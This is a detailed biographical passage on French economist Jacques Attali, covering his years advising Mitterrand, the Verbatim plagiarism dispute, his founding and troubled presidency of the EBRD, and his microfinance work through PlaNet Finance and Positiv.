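# Jacques Attali: career, public offices and books

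## Education, early career and ten years as Mitterrand's adviser, 1943–1991

Jacques Attali, born in Algiers on 1 November 1943, is a French economist, senior civil servant and writer. He spent ten years as a personal counsellor to François Mitterrand, the Socialist president of France from 1981 to 1995. He then ran an international bank, started a consulting firm and a charity, and chaired commissions for later presidents. According to the *Biography* on his website, he has written 86 books.

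### The schools and the Council of State

Much of Attali's career involved French institutions with no close equivalent abroad. The *grandes écoles* are schools outside the ordinary universities that admit students by competitive examination. The École Polytechnique trains engineers, many of them for the state, and Sciences Po teaches politics, economics and law. The École nationale d'administration (ENA) trained graduates of such schools to be senior civil servants, until another school replaced it in 2022. ENA ranked its students when they left, and those at the top had first choice of posts. Many chose the Council of State, which is both France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. The Council is one of the *grands corps*, small elite bodies of officials whose members can leave to work for a minister or a company and later return.

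Many of the people who took part in the main economic decision of Mitterrand's first years had attended one or more of the same three schools as Attali. In *France's 1983 "turn toward austerity" as a regulatory process*, the sociologist Eloire (2020) counted 34 participants, of whom 14 had been to ENA, 7 to Polytechnique and 18 to Sciences Po.

His family moved from Algiers to Paris in 1956, during the Algerian war of independence. At the Lycée Janson-de-Sailly he met Jean-Louis Bianco and Laurent Fabius, who both later worked with him under Mitterrand. He entered Polytechnique in 1963 and graduated in 1966. He came first in his class, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Jacques Attali*. He also took an engineering degree at the École des mines and a diploma at Sciences Po. He finished third in ENA's class of 1970 and joined the Council of State that year.

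The date of his economics doctorate is less certain. McGill University's *Jacques Attali* lists it as a 1972 degree from Paris-Dauphine University. EUmonitor's *J. (Jacques) Attali* gives 1979, along with the title of a dissertation from that year on the theory of "order from noise" in economics. The later date seems more reliable because a dissertation supports it, but France then awarded more than one grade of doctorate, so the two dates could belong to different degrees.

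From 1968 to 1985 Attali taught economics at Paris-Dauphine, Polytechnique and the École des Ponts et chaussées, another engineering school. At Dauphine he ran a small research laboratory, IRIS. Its members included Yves Stourdzé, whom Attali later chose to direct the Eureka technology programme.

### Joining Mitterrand

Attali met Mitterrand in 1968 while working as an ENA trainee in the Nièvre, the rural department that was Mitterrand's electoral base. *Attali, Jacques*, a 2009 entry by the historian Marco Gervasoni in an Italian dictionary of European integration (dizie.eu), describes this as their first meeting, but other accounts say they had met three years earlier. The discrepancy matters little, because they began working closely together only in December 1973, as Mitterrand prepared to run for president the following spring.

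According to several biographical profiles, Attali directed Mitterrand's 1974 campaign. In Gervasoni's account in dizie.eu, he had a smaller role, first advising on the programme and then heading the economic committee of a small campaign team, without belonging to the Socialist Party. Mitterrand lost in 1974 but won in 1981, when Attali, Fabius and Paul Quilès ran the election committee.

Between the two campaigns Attali helped to found Action Against Hunger (*Action contre la Faim*), an international aid organisation. McGill University dates this to 1979, while EUmonitor and the Berggruen Institute give 1980. Attali's *Biography* calls him the organisation's founder, but the McGill and EUmonitor profiles call him a "co-founder", which is the safer description.

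### The special adviser at work

According to dizie.eu, Mitterrand kept Attali out of the government of Pierre Mauroy, his first prime minister, because the Socialist leadership was uneasy with an ENA graduate and financial investor from outside the party. The obvious post for Attali at the Élysée, the president's office, was secretary general, but Pierre Bérégovoy already held it, so Mitterrand created the title of special adviser.

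Attali had the office next to the president's but ran no ministry. Every evening he sent Mitterrand notes on economics, politics, culture and whatever he had been reading. He attended cabinet meetings, the Defence Council and the president's meetings with foreign heads of state and government. In his published diary, which Eloire quotes, Attali wrote that his team was responsible for international summits and "having ideas". The team was Bianco, the diplomat Pierre Morel, and two young ENA graduates, Ségolène Royal and François Hollande, who became president in 2012. In *Fact or Fiction?*, a review of the diary for The Nation, the journalist Daniel Singer thought that nobody had ever clearly defined Attali's post, and described it as "a kind of superior private secretary".

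Attali's best-defined role was as a sherpa, the official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met for a few days each year. Their sherpas negotiated the agenda and draft conclusions in the preceding months, leaving the leaders to settle only the remaining disputes. Attali did this for France from 1981 and organised the two summits it hosted in his time, at Versailles in 1982 and at the Grande Arche in Paris in 1989. The second coincided with the bicentenary of the French Revolution, and Mitterrand also put him in charge of those celebrations. But a sherpa's influence was limited. Writing in The Nation, Singer read Attali's diary as showing that Washington dictated the timetable and conclusions of the Western leaders' meetings, regardless of what the Europeans privately thought of Ronald Reagan.

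### The argument over austerity, 1982–83

Mitterrand came to office promising to reduce unemployment by raising public spending and purchasing power. The stimulus was moderate, at 1.7% of GDP, compared with 2.3% under Jacques Chirac's conservative government in 1975. But France's main trading partners were following a quite different policy, and French demand drew in imports. The trade deficit rose from 0.8% of GDP in 1981 to 2.1% in 1982. Inflation was 13.4% in 1981 and 11.8% in 1982, and unemployment kept rising.

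The trouble eventually forced a decision about the franc, which belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS). Members of the system kept their exchange rates within agreed limits. Traders who saw a large deficit might sell francs, expecting them to lose value. The Bank of France would then have to buy francs with its foreign currency reserves, and if those ran out, the franc would drop out of the system. The government devalued the franc by 3% in October 1981 and by 5.75% in June 1982, when it also introduced a first austerity plan. After that, it could keep cutting spending and stay in the EMS with small supervised devaluations, or it could leave, let the franc float, and keep stimulating the economy.

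Eloire reconstructed the quarrel from 170 documents in the files of Élysée staff and checked the account against more than thirty memoirs, biographies and journalists' books. In 1981, 14 of the 34 participants favoured stimulus, 6 favoured austerity, and the rest had no known position. By March 1983, 9 favoured stimulus and 21 favoured austerity.

The early warnings came from others in government, not Attali. Jacques Delors, the finance minister, called for a "pause" in reforms in November 1981. By the end of that year, three advisers were pressing for austerity: Jean Peyrelevade in Mauroy's office, Philippe Lagayette at the finance ministry, and François-Xavier Stasse at the Élysée. Peyrelevade later said they joined forces to counterbalance Attali, "who was serving the president illusions". Mauroy came to agree with them in early 1982. When he sent Mitterrand a memo in favour of austerity,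 he took care not to mention it to Attali or Bérégovoy because he feared they would strike back. Attali also recorded the memo in his diary, commenting that it matched his own team's analysis. Eloire lists Attali among those who changed their minds, which is more consistent with Peyrelevade's account than with the diary.

In 1982, Attali was working for the austerity side. He, Stasse, Bianco, Christian Sautter and later Élisabeth Guigou formed a group known as the "Élysée five". They met daily and wrote memos on practical questions, such as how to reduce imports without leaving the EMS, or how to devalue without making unemployment worse. Guigou confirms the daily meetings in her memoirs. She also suggests that the memos did not persuade Mitterrand at once because he distrusted financiers and technocrats, and assumed that people who had all studied at the same school would think alike.

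In August 1982 Mitterrand, who wanted to hear the case for leaving the EMS, asked Attali to convene an informal group, which Mauroy nicknamed the "evening visitors". It included the ministers Fabius, Bérégovoy and Jean-Pierre Chevènement, the industrialist Jean Riboud and the press owner Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber. They met the president in the Élysée library and argued for leaving. Attali could sit with them and then go back to the colleagues who were drafting the opposite advice. Eloire thinks this double position was what mattered. Attali, Fabius and the minister Michel Rocard were the few people with both the schooling of the technicians and the standing of a politician, and a late shift among them appears to have been decisive.

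The evening visitors never agreed on why France should leave the EMS. Riboud wanted to free French companies from European constraints, while Chevènement and others wanted room for the left's programme. Fabius and Bérégovoy then withdrew their support for leaving. On 21 March 1983 Mitterrand kept the franc in the system, with a third devaluation, this time of 2.5%, and a second austerity plan. The plan included a forced loan from taxpayers, a 1% surcharge on taxable income, hospital charges and a limit on how much currency tourists could take abroad.

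dizie.eu credits Attali and Delors together with persuading Mitterrand. In CVCE's *Interview with Michel Camdessus* (2015), Camdessus, who ran the French Treasury at the time, says Mitterrand made the decision on Delors's advice. The evidence Eloire gathered supports a smaller role for Attali than dizie.eu gives him. Delors, Mauroy and their aides built the case for austerity, and seem to have secured the plan of June 1982 while they still considered Attali an opponent. Attali contributed later, in the months when membership of the EMS was at stake, largely by continuing to put the argument to a reluctant Mitterrand.

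Historians also disagree about how much room any adviser had. Many now see a gradual change in policy that began in late 1981 or 1982, and Attali himself went on defending the view that the March 1983 plan continued existing policy. According to *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis. European influences and solidarity*, however, March 1983 was a turning point. Fear of a financial crisis and of intervention by the International Monetary Fund brought it on, and negotiations between France and Germany largely resolved it. If that is right, it mattered less which advisers Mitterrand listened to.

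### Eureka

Fabius replaced Mauroy as prime minister in July 1984. Mitterrand sent Fabius a letter calling for modernisation and for European institutions of knowledge and technology. According to dizie.eu, Attali wrote the letter. Eureka, a European programme for industrial research, grew out of the same concern.

Eureka also had an American cause. In March 1983 Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a search for weapons that could stop Soviet nuclear missiles. It soon became a six-year research programme costing $33 billion, a figure given in *The case of the US Strategic Defence Initiative*. Carton's *EUREKA* (1987) treats the European programme as a response to the technological challenge of that research. The French version was officially non-military. Morel, from Attali's team, thought of the name.

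Mitterrand opened Eureka's founding conference in Paris in July 1985 with a pledge of $115 million. The sponsors then got stuck on what to do next, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). In October, senior officials met in Bonn to prepare a second conference. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 'Eureka'* (1985), a summary of the talks, shows France and Germany on one side and Italy on the other. Ministers agreed on the principles in Hanover on 6 November.

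In Eureka, companies choose the subjects and set up projects across borders, often with universities or institutes, and governments pay through their own national agencies rather than a central fund. A secretariat of about 40 people has worked in Brussels since 1987, in premises that the Belgian science policy office pays for, according to Eureka's *About us* page. The programme involved more than 11,000 partners in its first twenty years, according to CORDIS's *EUREKA's anniversary report*, and 47 countries now belong. This arrangement makes it hard to say what Eureka itself achieved, since some of the companies might have found the money at home anyway. Engineers invented the MP3 audio format, though the Berggruen Institute credits the invention to Eureka, which is a funding network.

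Biographies of Attali date Eureka to 1980, 1984 or 1985. The right date should be 1985, the year Eureka itself gives, when 18 countries and the European Commission signed up. According to dizie.eu, Attali was working on the plan in 1984. Whether he was "the founder", as his *Biography* says, depends on what the word means. Eureka's *A 40-year-old framework for global innovation cooperation has never been more relevant* calls the idea "Attali's vision" but credits the decisive actions to the people who championed it, including Mitterrand, the German chancellor Helmut Kohl and the French research minister Hubert Curien. ZSI, an Austrian research centre, names Mitterrand and Kohl as the main founders. It seems that Attali originated the project and Mitterrand was able to bring other governments into it.

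### *Verbatim*

Attali remained Mitterrand's adviser until 1991, according to dizie.eu, EUmonitor, the Berggruen Institute and the library record of the last volume of his diary, *Verbatim. 3, Chronique des années 1988-1991* (Attali, 1995). Some accounts instead have him leaving the Élysée in August 1989, shortly after he had proposed a European bank to Mitterrand.

That diary caused him more trouble than anything he had done in the job. The first volume, *Verbatim. Tome 1, Chronique des années 1981-1986* (Attali, 1993), appeared in May 1993 and runs to 957 pages. Attali said that since his first day in the office next to the president's, he had felt a duty to give as full an account as possible. The book mixes reported conversation with documents and comment, and includes small details, such as Margaret Thatcher powdering her nose at a summit while Mitterrand signs postcards. It had sold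 120,000 copies by late July.

Within weeks *Le Nouvel Observateur*, a magazine that had itself printed long extracts, accused Attali of plagiarism. Doyle (1993), in *Big-spending bank chief crosses words over book*, set out the charge. Attali had allegedly used 43 passages, each of 10 to 30 lines, from recorded interviews that Elie Wiesel, the writer and Nobel peace laureate, had held with Mitterrand for a book of their own. Secretaries at the Élysée had typed up the tapes in three copies, and Attali had held on to one. Wiesel said that Attali had credited only three of the passages. Wiesel's publisher, Odile Jacob, made a more damaging point, which appears in The Independent's *Attali denies Mitterrand wants book withdrawn* (1993). The conversations dated from 1988, and Attali had inserted them under false dates in a chronicle that stops in 1986. (*Le Nouvel Observateur* put the interviews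 in 1987, which makes no difference to the objection.)

Attali replied that he had arranged the interviews, attended all but one and taken his own minutes. He also said that Mitterrand "reread line by line the proofs of my book". In July 1993 the *International Herald Tribune* reported that Mitterrand wanted the book withdrawn. Attali's lawyer denied that Attali or his publisher had received any such request, and the president's office declined to comment. According to later accounts, Mitterrand confirmed in a long interview that he had asked Attali to write the book and had been able to correct it.

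Two legal disputes followed. Attali announced that he would sue *Le Nouvel Observateur*, and biographical accounts say he won a libel case in 1993. The other dispute is better documented. Wiesel's publisher sued over the 43 passages and lost, and The Independent's *Wiesel appeal* (1994) reported in June 1994 that the publisher would appeal. When the Wiesel–Mitterrand book came out in April 1995, JTA's *Mitterrand Defends Friendship with Bousquet in New Wiesel Book* (1995) still reported the outcome as a Paris court's finding that Attali's publisher had not committed plagiarism.

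The ruling settles whether Attali could print the words, a question that turned on his presence in the room and Mitterrand's consent. It doesn't explain how a conversation from 1987 or 1988 could appear in a diary of 1981–1986, which matters more to anyone using *Verbatim* as history. Singer, in The Nation, noted that some of the people who appear in the book had also called it inaccurate. He doubted the exactness of its documents and conversations but still found useful material on the Falklands war and the Lebanese crisis. A warmer review in a Czech journal, also titled *Verbatim*, describes a political diary as always an important source, above all when it records the exact words of closed meetings, but the exact words and their dates are the weak point of this diary.

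Eloire treats Attali's memoir as one among many and cites it only to support the archives, because participants tend to reconstruct events afterwards. Other sources sometimes confirm Attali's account. Guigou, for example, remembered the daily meetings of the Élysée five just as he did. Such checks don't resolve his disagreement with Peyrelevade about when he came to support austerity.

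## Founding and leading the EBRD, 1989–1993

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) is a London bank, owned mainly by governments, that lends to and invests in former communist countries to help them become market economies and democracies. Attali came up with the idea, proposed it to Mitterrand in September 1989, saw it through to a treaty in May 1990 and became the bank's first president when it opened in April 1991. He left in July 1993, after a scandal over how much the bank had spent on itself.

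Kilpatrick's *After the Berlin Wall* (2020) gives a detailed account of these years. Kilpatrick worked at the bank, which owns the book's copyright, though the bank's president at the time writes in the foreword that it is "not an official history". The book's scenes of private bargaining come largely from two books by Attali, *Europe(s)* (1994) and the last volume of *Verbatim*, so they mostly give Attali's version. In places Kilpatrick could check them against British government papers.

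### From proposal to summit decision

At the Paris summit of July 1989, the G7 leaders asked the European Commission to coordinate aid to Poland and Hungary. Attali thought the job belonged to France and urged Mitterrand to reclaim it, but Mitterrand refused. In early September Attali proposed a "Bank for Europe", which would belong to all European countries, including the Soviet Union, and finance projects of common interest. In *Lignes d'horizon* (1990), he argued that the United States and Japan dominated the world economy and that a single European market of more than 500 million people, East and West, could match them.

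Most French officials were sceptical of the proposed bank. The World Bank was already active in Poland and Hungary, and the European Community had its own lender, the European Investment Bank. Attali replied that the European Investment Bank concentrated on public infrastructure, while the East badly needed private companies. He drafted articles for the new bank from the legal texts of the World Bank and similar lenders. Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the French Treasury, was one of his few supporters.

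Mitterrand announced the idea to the European Parliament on 25 October. An Élysée adviser had cut it from the speech and told Attali that nobody in the administration believed in it, but Attali persuaded Mitterrand to restore the passage.

Two weeks later the Berlin Wall opened. Western governments now needed to do something visible for the East, and few had an alternative. At a dinner in Paris on 18 November, the Dutch prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, said there were enough institutions already, and Margaret Thatcher called the proposed bank "one more bureaucracy". Mitterrand commissioned a study anyway. The European Community's twelve leaders approved the bank in Strasbourg on 9 December. Thatcher had agreed on condition that it admit all members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. This condition opened the bank to the United States and Japan.

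Attali wrote in his diary that this was the end of the dream of a strictly European institution. He never decided whether the British had planned it or improvised. Kilpatrick's archival evidence suggests that they had planned it and that France had partly accepted the plan. Thatcher's officials had advised her to resist the bank or, failing that, to make sure it included the OECD countries. On 1 December, after an Élysée briefing, the British ambassador reported that France would not object to American and Japanese participation if somebody raised it.

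### The bargains in the treaty

Negotiations opened in Paris in January 1990 with 36 delegations. The hardest question was Soviet borrowing. David Mulford of the US Treasury said that Congress would not let a nuclear-armed enemy borrow from a bank that American money had helped finance. The Soviet delegation offered to borrow no more than its own capital contribution. The United States, Britain and Japan held out for a tighter limit, the part of that contribution that Moscow would actually pay in, which came to ECU 180 million over three years. (The ECU, a unit of account based on Community currencies, was worth about $1.30 at the time.) Raising the limit later would require 85% of the votes, so the United States could block an increase with either Japan or Britain.

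France and Germany wanted capital of ECU 15 billion and the United States wanted 5 billion. They settled on 10 billion. Members would pay in 30% of this and guarantee the rest. The United States took the largest single share, 10%. The Community's members and two of its institutions together held 51%.

The governments also disagreed about who should get the money. The United States, Japan and Britain wanted the bank to support only private companies and privatisation. Many of the Europeans thought private companies would take years to develop, and would need roads, power and telephones first. The compromise limited the state sector to 40% of the bank's business. The bank could not lend to support government budgets. Its members also limited its work to countries committed to multiparty democracy, a political condition that earlier international lenders had avoided.

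The choice of president and headquarters became tied to a separate dispute over voting shares in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where Japan's economic growth was about to push Britain down the ranking. The G7's finance officials put together a package in which Japan and Germany would share second place in the IMF, and Britain and France would share fourth. London would get the new bank, a Frenchman would run it for a single term, and an American would be his deputy. Some smaller countries resented this, and the Dutch had their own candidate, so the members voted on 19 May. Attali won 32 of the 40 votes.

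Forty countries and two European institutions signed the EBRD's founding treaty at the Élysée on 29 May 1990. Attali considered the result more Anglo-Saxon than European, though the United States and Britain had had to accept Soviet membership and a French president.

### The bank under Attali

Attali had never worked in a bank or managed a large organisation. He wrote later that he had deliberately made the EBRD political as well as economic, knowing that this would make him "an enemy a day". Some of the trouble came from his conduct. He arrived an hour late for the first meeting of prospective shareholders in July 1990, gave a long speech about how he intended to run the bank, and left soon after lunch. Delegates went away worried that he wanted too much power for the president and too little for the board.

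Early on, Attali split the bank's operations between two vice-presidents, one for development lending, mostly to the public sector, and one for merchant banking with private companies. The split had a practical basis, since loans to governments and investments in companies need different skills. But Kilpatrick says a key reason was political. Attali had to accept an American as his deputy, and a second, European vice-president would limit American influence. The split caused lasting difficulty because the two departments ended up pursuing similar goals in the same countries, which confused clients and set colleagues against each other.

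The board approved the first loan on 25 June 1991, less than three months after the bank opened. The loan provided $50 million to a Polish bank, which was to lend it to heating companies to save energy and reduce pollution. In September the board approved loans and investments for a Hungarian packaging company, a fund for small Czechoslovak businesses and a Dutch bank's lending in the region. In November it approved two Soviet projects, an international telephone system for Moscow and drilling rigs for Siberia. Results were mixed. Most of the Polish loan was never used because the heating companies were in such poor financial shape, and the American sponsors of the rigs pulled out after the Russian government taxed oil exports.

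The bank started at a bad time. Output in central Europe and the Baltic states fell by 10.7% in 1991, and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia and the division of Czechoslovakia helped to raise the number of countries the bank served from 7 to 25 by the end of 1993. The 60% rule made the bank's work harder because there were few private companies to lend to. Thomson (1993), in *Attali runs out of credit*, called the rule "a tall order" in ruined economies and thought Attali had taken the blame for its effects. But the rule can't explain everything, because the bank had still only reached an even split between public and private business in 1994, so in practice it had not been turning away public projects to meet it.

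Attali gave much of his attention to the Soviet Union. On a visit to Moscow in September 1990, he asked Mikhail Gorbachev what sort of project would capture people's imagination, and suggested a high-speed railway to the West or a communications satellite. According to the record of the meeting, the Soviet side answered that people had had enough of grandiose schemes and would prefer a regular supply of meat.

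In June 1991 Attali circulated a paper urging the G7 to invite Gorbachev to its London summit the following month. The American and British governments did not want to raise hopes of aid they did not intend to give. Attali then invited Gorbachev to London himself, as president of the EBRD, and Gorbachev accepted. By Attali's account, a telephone conversation with John Major, the British prime minister, put an end to that visit. The G7 instead received Gorbachev in a special session outside the formal summit. He obtained a form of association with the IMF and the World Bank that provided advice but no loans. Attali may well have helped secure the invitation, and Henry Kissinger wrote at the time that Attali had "triggered a stampede". But he did not change what the governments were willing to pay. British papers released much later contain another of his plans, to write off $60 billion of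 Soviet debt in exchange for nuclear warheads.

Attali had more success with nuclear safety, an issue he had been pressing for some time. In 1992 the G7 leaders, worried about Soviet-designed reactors, agreed in Munich to set up an international safety fund that the EBRD would coordinate. That work eventually led to the structure that now encloses the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl.

### The spending affair

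On 13 April 1993, shortly before the bank's annual meeting, the *Financial Times* reported that the EBRD had spent more on itself than on loans to eastern Europe. The bank had spent £55.5 million fitting out its headquarters at One Exchange Square in the City of London, including £750,000 to replace the marble in the entrance hall with a paler Italian kind. It had also paid £600,000 for chartered jets, although *The Independent* once put this at £750,000. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s "Development Bank Blasted on Spending" also reported £250,000 for works of art and £52,000 for a Christmas party.

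Attali confirmed the most damaging figures: since 1991 the bank had spent £200 million on overheads and paid out a little over £100 million in loans. Two months later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hard Questions for EBRD After President Resigns* described the whole £200 million as the cost of the headquarters rather than as overheads.

This ratio is a poor measure of waste at a new lender. A bank has to hire staff, find offices and write its rules before it can lend, and it pays to fit out a building only once. It also pays out loans in stages, often long after the contract is signed. By the end of 1992 the EBRD had signed 36 projects worth just under ECU 1 billion but had paid out only about a tenth of that. Its overheads were less than a third of the value of the projects it had signed. That share is too low, since some of those loans, like the Polish one, were never fully used, but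 it better reflects how much business the bank was doing. Michael Hodges, a banking specialist at the London School of Economics, expected the bank to need four or five years to be fully running.

The shareholders had also chosen some of the costs. The United States had insisted on a board that worked full-time in London at the bank's expense, while most European governments would have been content with one that did not. The bank therefore paid for 23 directors and their deputies and secretaries. The board had also approved the choice of One Exchange Square.

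At a press conference on 22 April, Attali said the bank should not have replaced the marble, but he declined to apologise for the spending in general (Torday 1993, *Attali pledges to learn from criticism of spending*). He ruled out resigning. He promised the directors stronger powers and an audit of the start-up costs, and took budgets away from his chief of staff, Pierre Pissaloux. Elsewhere he called the overheads "well spent" and denied any part in the decision about the marble.

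### Resignation, audit and departure

New disclosures and a revolt by his staff seem to have finally forced Attali out. He had drawn up a reorganisation to deal with the overlap between the two banking departments. It included a senior post for Ernest Stern of the World Bank, and Attali's American deputy, Ronald Freeman, threatened to resign if it meant a demotion. According to The Independent's *'Gravy train' bank chief forced out*, work at the bank had almost stopped and many senior officials were threatening to leave. Insiders thought this might have mattered more than the stories about money.

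On 24 June the *Financial Times* asked Attali's office about a trip to Tokyo. He had accepted $30,000 for a speech, against the bank's rules, and the bank had reimbursed him twice for the same first-class fare. Attali said he had given the fee to charity and the double payment was an administrative muddle.

He announced his resignation to the board the next day, 25 June. In his statement he blamed press attention for harming the bank, and said he knew of nothing he had done that was "worthy of reproach". He planned to stay until the autumn, while the governors looked for a successor. Two days before the announcement, a British minister had told parliament that the audit committee would report on 15 July, as recorded in Hansard (1993).

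The committee quarrelled over how much of its report on Attali to publish. Some members wanted to leave out the more embarrassing details, such as £20,000 of expenses on a bank credit card, which Attali said were for business and later repaid. Rodgers (1993), in *Report on Attali will not be censored*, reported that the members who wanted full publication had won.

The committee presented its findings at midnight on 15 July. According to the newspaper reports on which Kilpatrick relies, the auditors saw no evidence of fraud and recommended no disciplinary action, but criticised the marble and several other expenses. Attali left on 16 July, months earlier than he had planned, saying this was in the bank's best interests. Freeman took over temporarily.

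The audit therefore supports Attali against any charge of dishonesty, but not his statement that he had done nothing worthy of reproach. His critics also had broader complaints. Thomson said Attali was late for meetings, took up initiatives but did little about them, and could not put his vision into effect. Hodges, who had been patient about the slow start, called Attali's style "abrasive" and said his team was too careful with its lending. An internal report earlier in 1993 found that the bank had failed to make a "coherent contribution" to the region's transition.

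Some French politicians saw an Anglo-Saxon conspiracy against Attali. The United States had opposed his presidency from the beginning, and Mitterrand could do less to protect him after the right won the French elections in March 1993. But the rivalry between the two banking departments came from Attali's own design for the bank, and hostile governments seem unlikely to have caused a revolt among its staff.

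### De Larosière's repairs

On 19 August 1993 the governors elected another Frenchman, Jacques de Larosière, who had run the IMF and the Bank of France. He later wrote that he had found the EBRD "in complete disarray". On his first day he closed the gourmet restaurant and gave up the large presidential office. He limited staff to economy-class flights, froze hiring, sublet some floors, disbanded Attali's private office and ended its political work.

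His reorganisation mattered more than the savings. He merged the two banking departments under Freeman. Every project now needed approval from both a country team, which dealt with the government, and a sector team, which knew the industry. The bank also expanded from 12 local offices at the start of 1994 to 30 by mid-1999, and reached small businesses by lending through local banks.

Administrative expenses were ECU 137 million in both 1993 and 1997, while operating income rose from ECU 191 million to ECU 346 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Has EBRD Revised Its Gucci Ways to Aid Ex-Communist States?* reported that at the 1995 annual meeting the British finance minister still thought administration cost far too much, and that the American delegate complained about the expense of the full-time board. But a year later the governors doubled the bank's capital to ECU 20 billion.

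De Larosière probably gets slightly too much credit for this recovery. In 1993 the bank signed about ECU 1.5 billion of business, more than in its first two years combined, and made a small profit, its first. Attali was president for the first half of the year, and many of those projects must have begun under him. Economic conditions in the region were also starting to improve. But after Attali left, the bank's departments began to work together and its shareholders trusted it with more money.

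Much of what the governments agreed in 1990 survived both presidents. The bank kept its political conditions, its shareholders from outside Europe and its preference for private companies, which accounted for 70% of its operations by 1997, according to a spokeswoman quoted in RFE/RL's *Europe* (1997). By 2020 it had more than 70 shareholders and had invested over €145 billion. The marble was still there when Kochan's *Why the marble remains tarnished* (2001) described a more modest bank run by technocrats. In 2019 the EBRD announced that it would move to Canary Wharf, the London district where the British government had wanted to put it before Attali chose another site.

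## Consulting, microfinance and reports to French governments since 1993

After resigning from the EBRD, Attali went back to Paris and did not run another public institution. He worked as a consultant, founded a charity and wrote advisory reports for governments of the left and the right.

In 1994 he set up Attali & Associates, a firm that advises companies on strategy, corporate finance and venture capital. According to the World Economic Forum's profile of Attali, the firm specialises in new technologies.

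His first big report was on universities. Claude Allègre, education minister in a Socialist-led government, asked for it in 1997. France then had a confusing range of degrees of different lengths, few of which matched anything abroad. In 1998 Attali's group proposed three common stages, ending three, five and eight years after the school-leaving examination. From 2002 France introduced a very similar bachelor–master–doctorate system. But Allègre was already negotiating with other governments. In May 1998 France, Germany, Italy and Britain agreed to bring their degrees closer together, and 29 countries signed a similar declaration in Bologna a year later. France would probably have adopted something like this system without Attali's report, though the report gave Allègre a French plan to work from.

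### PlaNet Finance and its successors

Attali launched PlaNet Finance in October 1998 to develop microfinance, which provides small loans and other financial services to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. The group mostly worked with lenders rather than borrowers. A small lender in Togo or Madagascar might have plenty of reliable customers but poor accounts, no suitable software and no way of reaching foreign investors. PlaNet Finance trained such lenders' staff and helped with their computer systems. A subsidiary, PlaNet Rating, assessed lenders so that investors could judge the risk, and other parts of the group supplied money.

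The sums were small at first. A fund for young lenders in countries with little foreign investment had assets of $407,129 in November 2005, according to MicroCapital. That year PlaNet Finance and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, started a much larger investment company called PlaNet Bank. IFC provided €6 million of the company's €31.5 million capital (IFC, 2005), and the French companies AXA and Société Générale also invested. PlaNet Bank planned to create or buy into 15 lenders within five years, at least 60% of them in Africa, and to finance more than 300,000 small businesses. PlaNet Finance had more than 150 staff in 15 countries at the time.

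Accounts differ on who founded PlaNet Finance. The organisation used to name Attali and Arnaud Ventura, as MicroCapital does. In 2026 Attali instead named himself, the Bangladeshi microfinance pioneer Muhammad Yunus and Abdou Diouf, who was president of Senegal in 1998. The older version, which credits Ventura, seems safer, at least on who set up the organisation.

In 2006 the board decided to start a programme in France. The programme soon became independent, and the French and international arms have since separated. PlaNet Finance became Positive Planet in 2015, and its international arm took the name Positive Planet International in 2017. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2023*, the international arm joined Groupe SOS, a large French non-profit group, in 2021 and became PPI (People Power Inclusion); its only members are Groupe SOS associations, and Attali has no role in its governance.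 In April 2026 Groupe SOS (2026) announced PPI's merger with another of its organisations under the name PULSE.

Attali still presides over the French half, which is now called Positiv but appears as Positive Planet in its *Rapport d'activité 2022* (2024). Its staff look for would-be entrepreneurs in poor suburbs, working from offices at the foot of housing blocks and, in Rouen, from a bus. The main programme has 11 modules, which run from the first idea to registering a business. A more intensive programme trains groups of 15 for 287 hours over up to six months. Positiv then refers participants to lenders and does not make loans itself.

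In 2025 Positiv received 3,300 people, supported 1,800 of them and counted 800 new businesses, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). It had about 63 employees and worked in 170 neighbourhoods across six regions. Its income was €5.29 million, about three-quarters of it public money. It spent €5.54 million, or roughly €3,000 for each person supported, leaving a deficit of €253,000. Positiv blamed the deficit on pressure on public funding, covered it from reserves and expects to balance its budget in 2026. Claudia Ruzza runs the organisation from day to day. Attali, who turned 83 in November 2026, no longer leads the board alone, as a new vice-president, Karim Tadjeddine, supervises a small committee that meets every month.

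### How many people, and how much help?

The Tokyo Forum's 2021 speaker profile of Attali credits the Positive Planet organisations with supporting "more than 11 million micro-entrepreneurs". In 2023, PPI reported a figure of 14.5 million entrepreneurs and farmers since 1998, through 623 projects in 77 countries. Around the same time, its affiliate Positive Planet US reported 2 million beneficiaries.

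These figures can't all be counts of the same thing. PPI reported 3,241 participants in its activities in 2022 and 12,482 in 2023, its best-documented recent years. Positiv has supported nearly 30,000 people since it began. At such rates it would take centuries to reach 11 million. The organisation was bigger in the 2000s, but most of the millions are probably customers of lenders that it advised, rated or financed. Advice to a lender can help its customers, but an outsider can't tell how many of them would have got the same loan anyway.

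The best evidence on how microloans affect borrowers comes from randomised trials, in which researchers offer credit to some people or places, chosen by lot, and compare them with the rest. In 2015 an economics journal published six such trials, from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman, 2015), the introduction to those trials, concluded that the effects were modestly positive but not transformative. Some borrowers expanded their businesses or gained more freedom in how they worked and spent, but average household incomes did not clearly rise. The trials also gave little support to the fear that microcredit traps large numbers of people in debt.

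Later work has complicated this a little. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) pooled seven trials and again found small and uncertain average effects. Any larger gains were among households that already had a business. *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (Breza and Kinnan, 2021) found that wages and consumption fell when microlending suddenly collapsed in parts of India, which suggests that credit can also help people who never borrow.

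None of these studies tested PlaNet Finance or its successors, but they give reason not to treat the number of borrowers as the number of people who escaped poverty. Positiv says that 85% of the businesses it supports are still active after three years, but this does not show how much its support helped. People who finish a long course are unusually determined, and Positiv gives no comparable figure for similar people who did not have its help.

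### The growth commission

In July 2007 Nicolas Sarkozy, the newly elected conservative president, asked Attali to chair a commission on what was holding back the French economy. The *Décret instituant une commission pour la libération de la croissance française*, which created it that August, came with a diagnosis that growth was faster in neighbouring countries and unemployment often lower, that French research and training were inadequate, and that "rents" (incomes that some groups owed to protection from competition) had built up.

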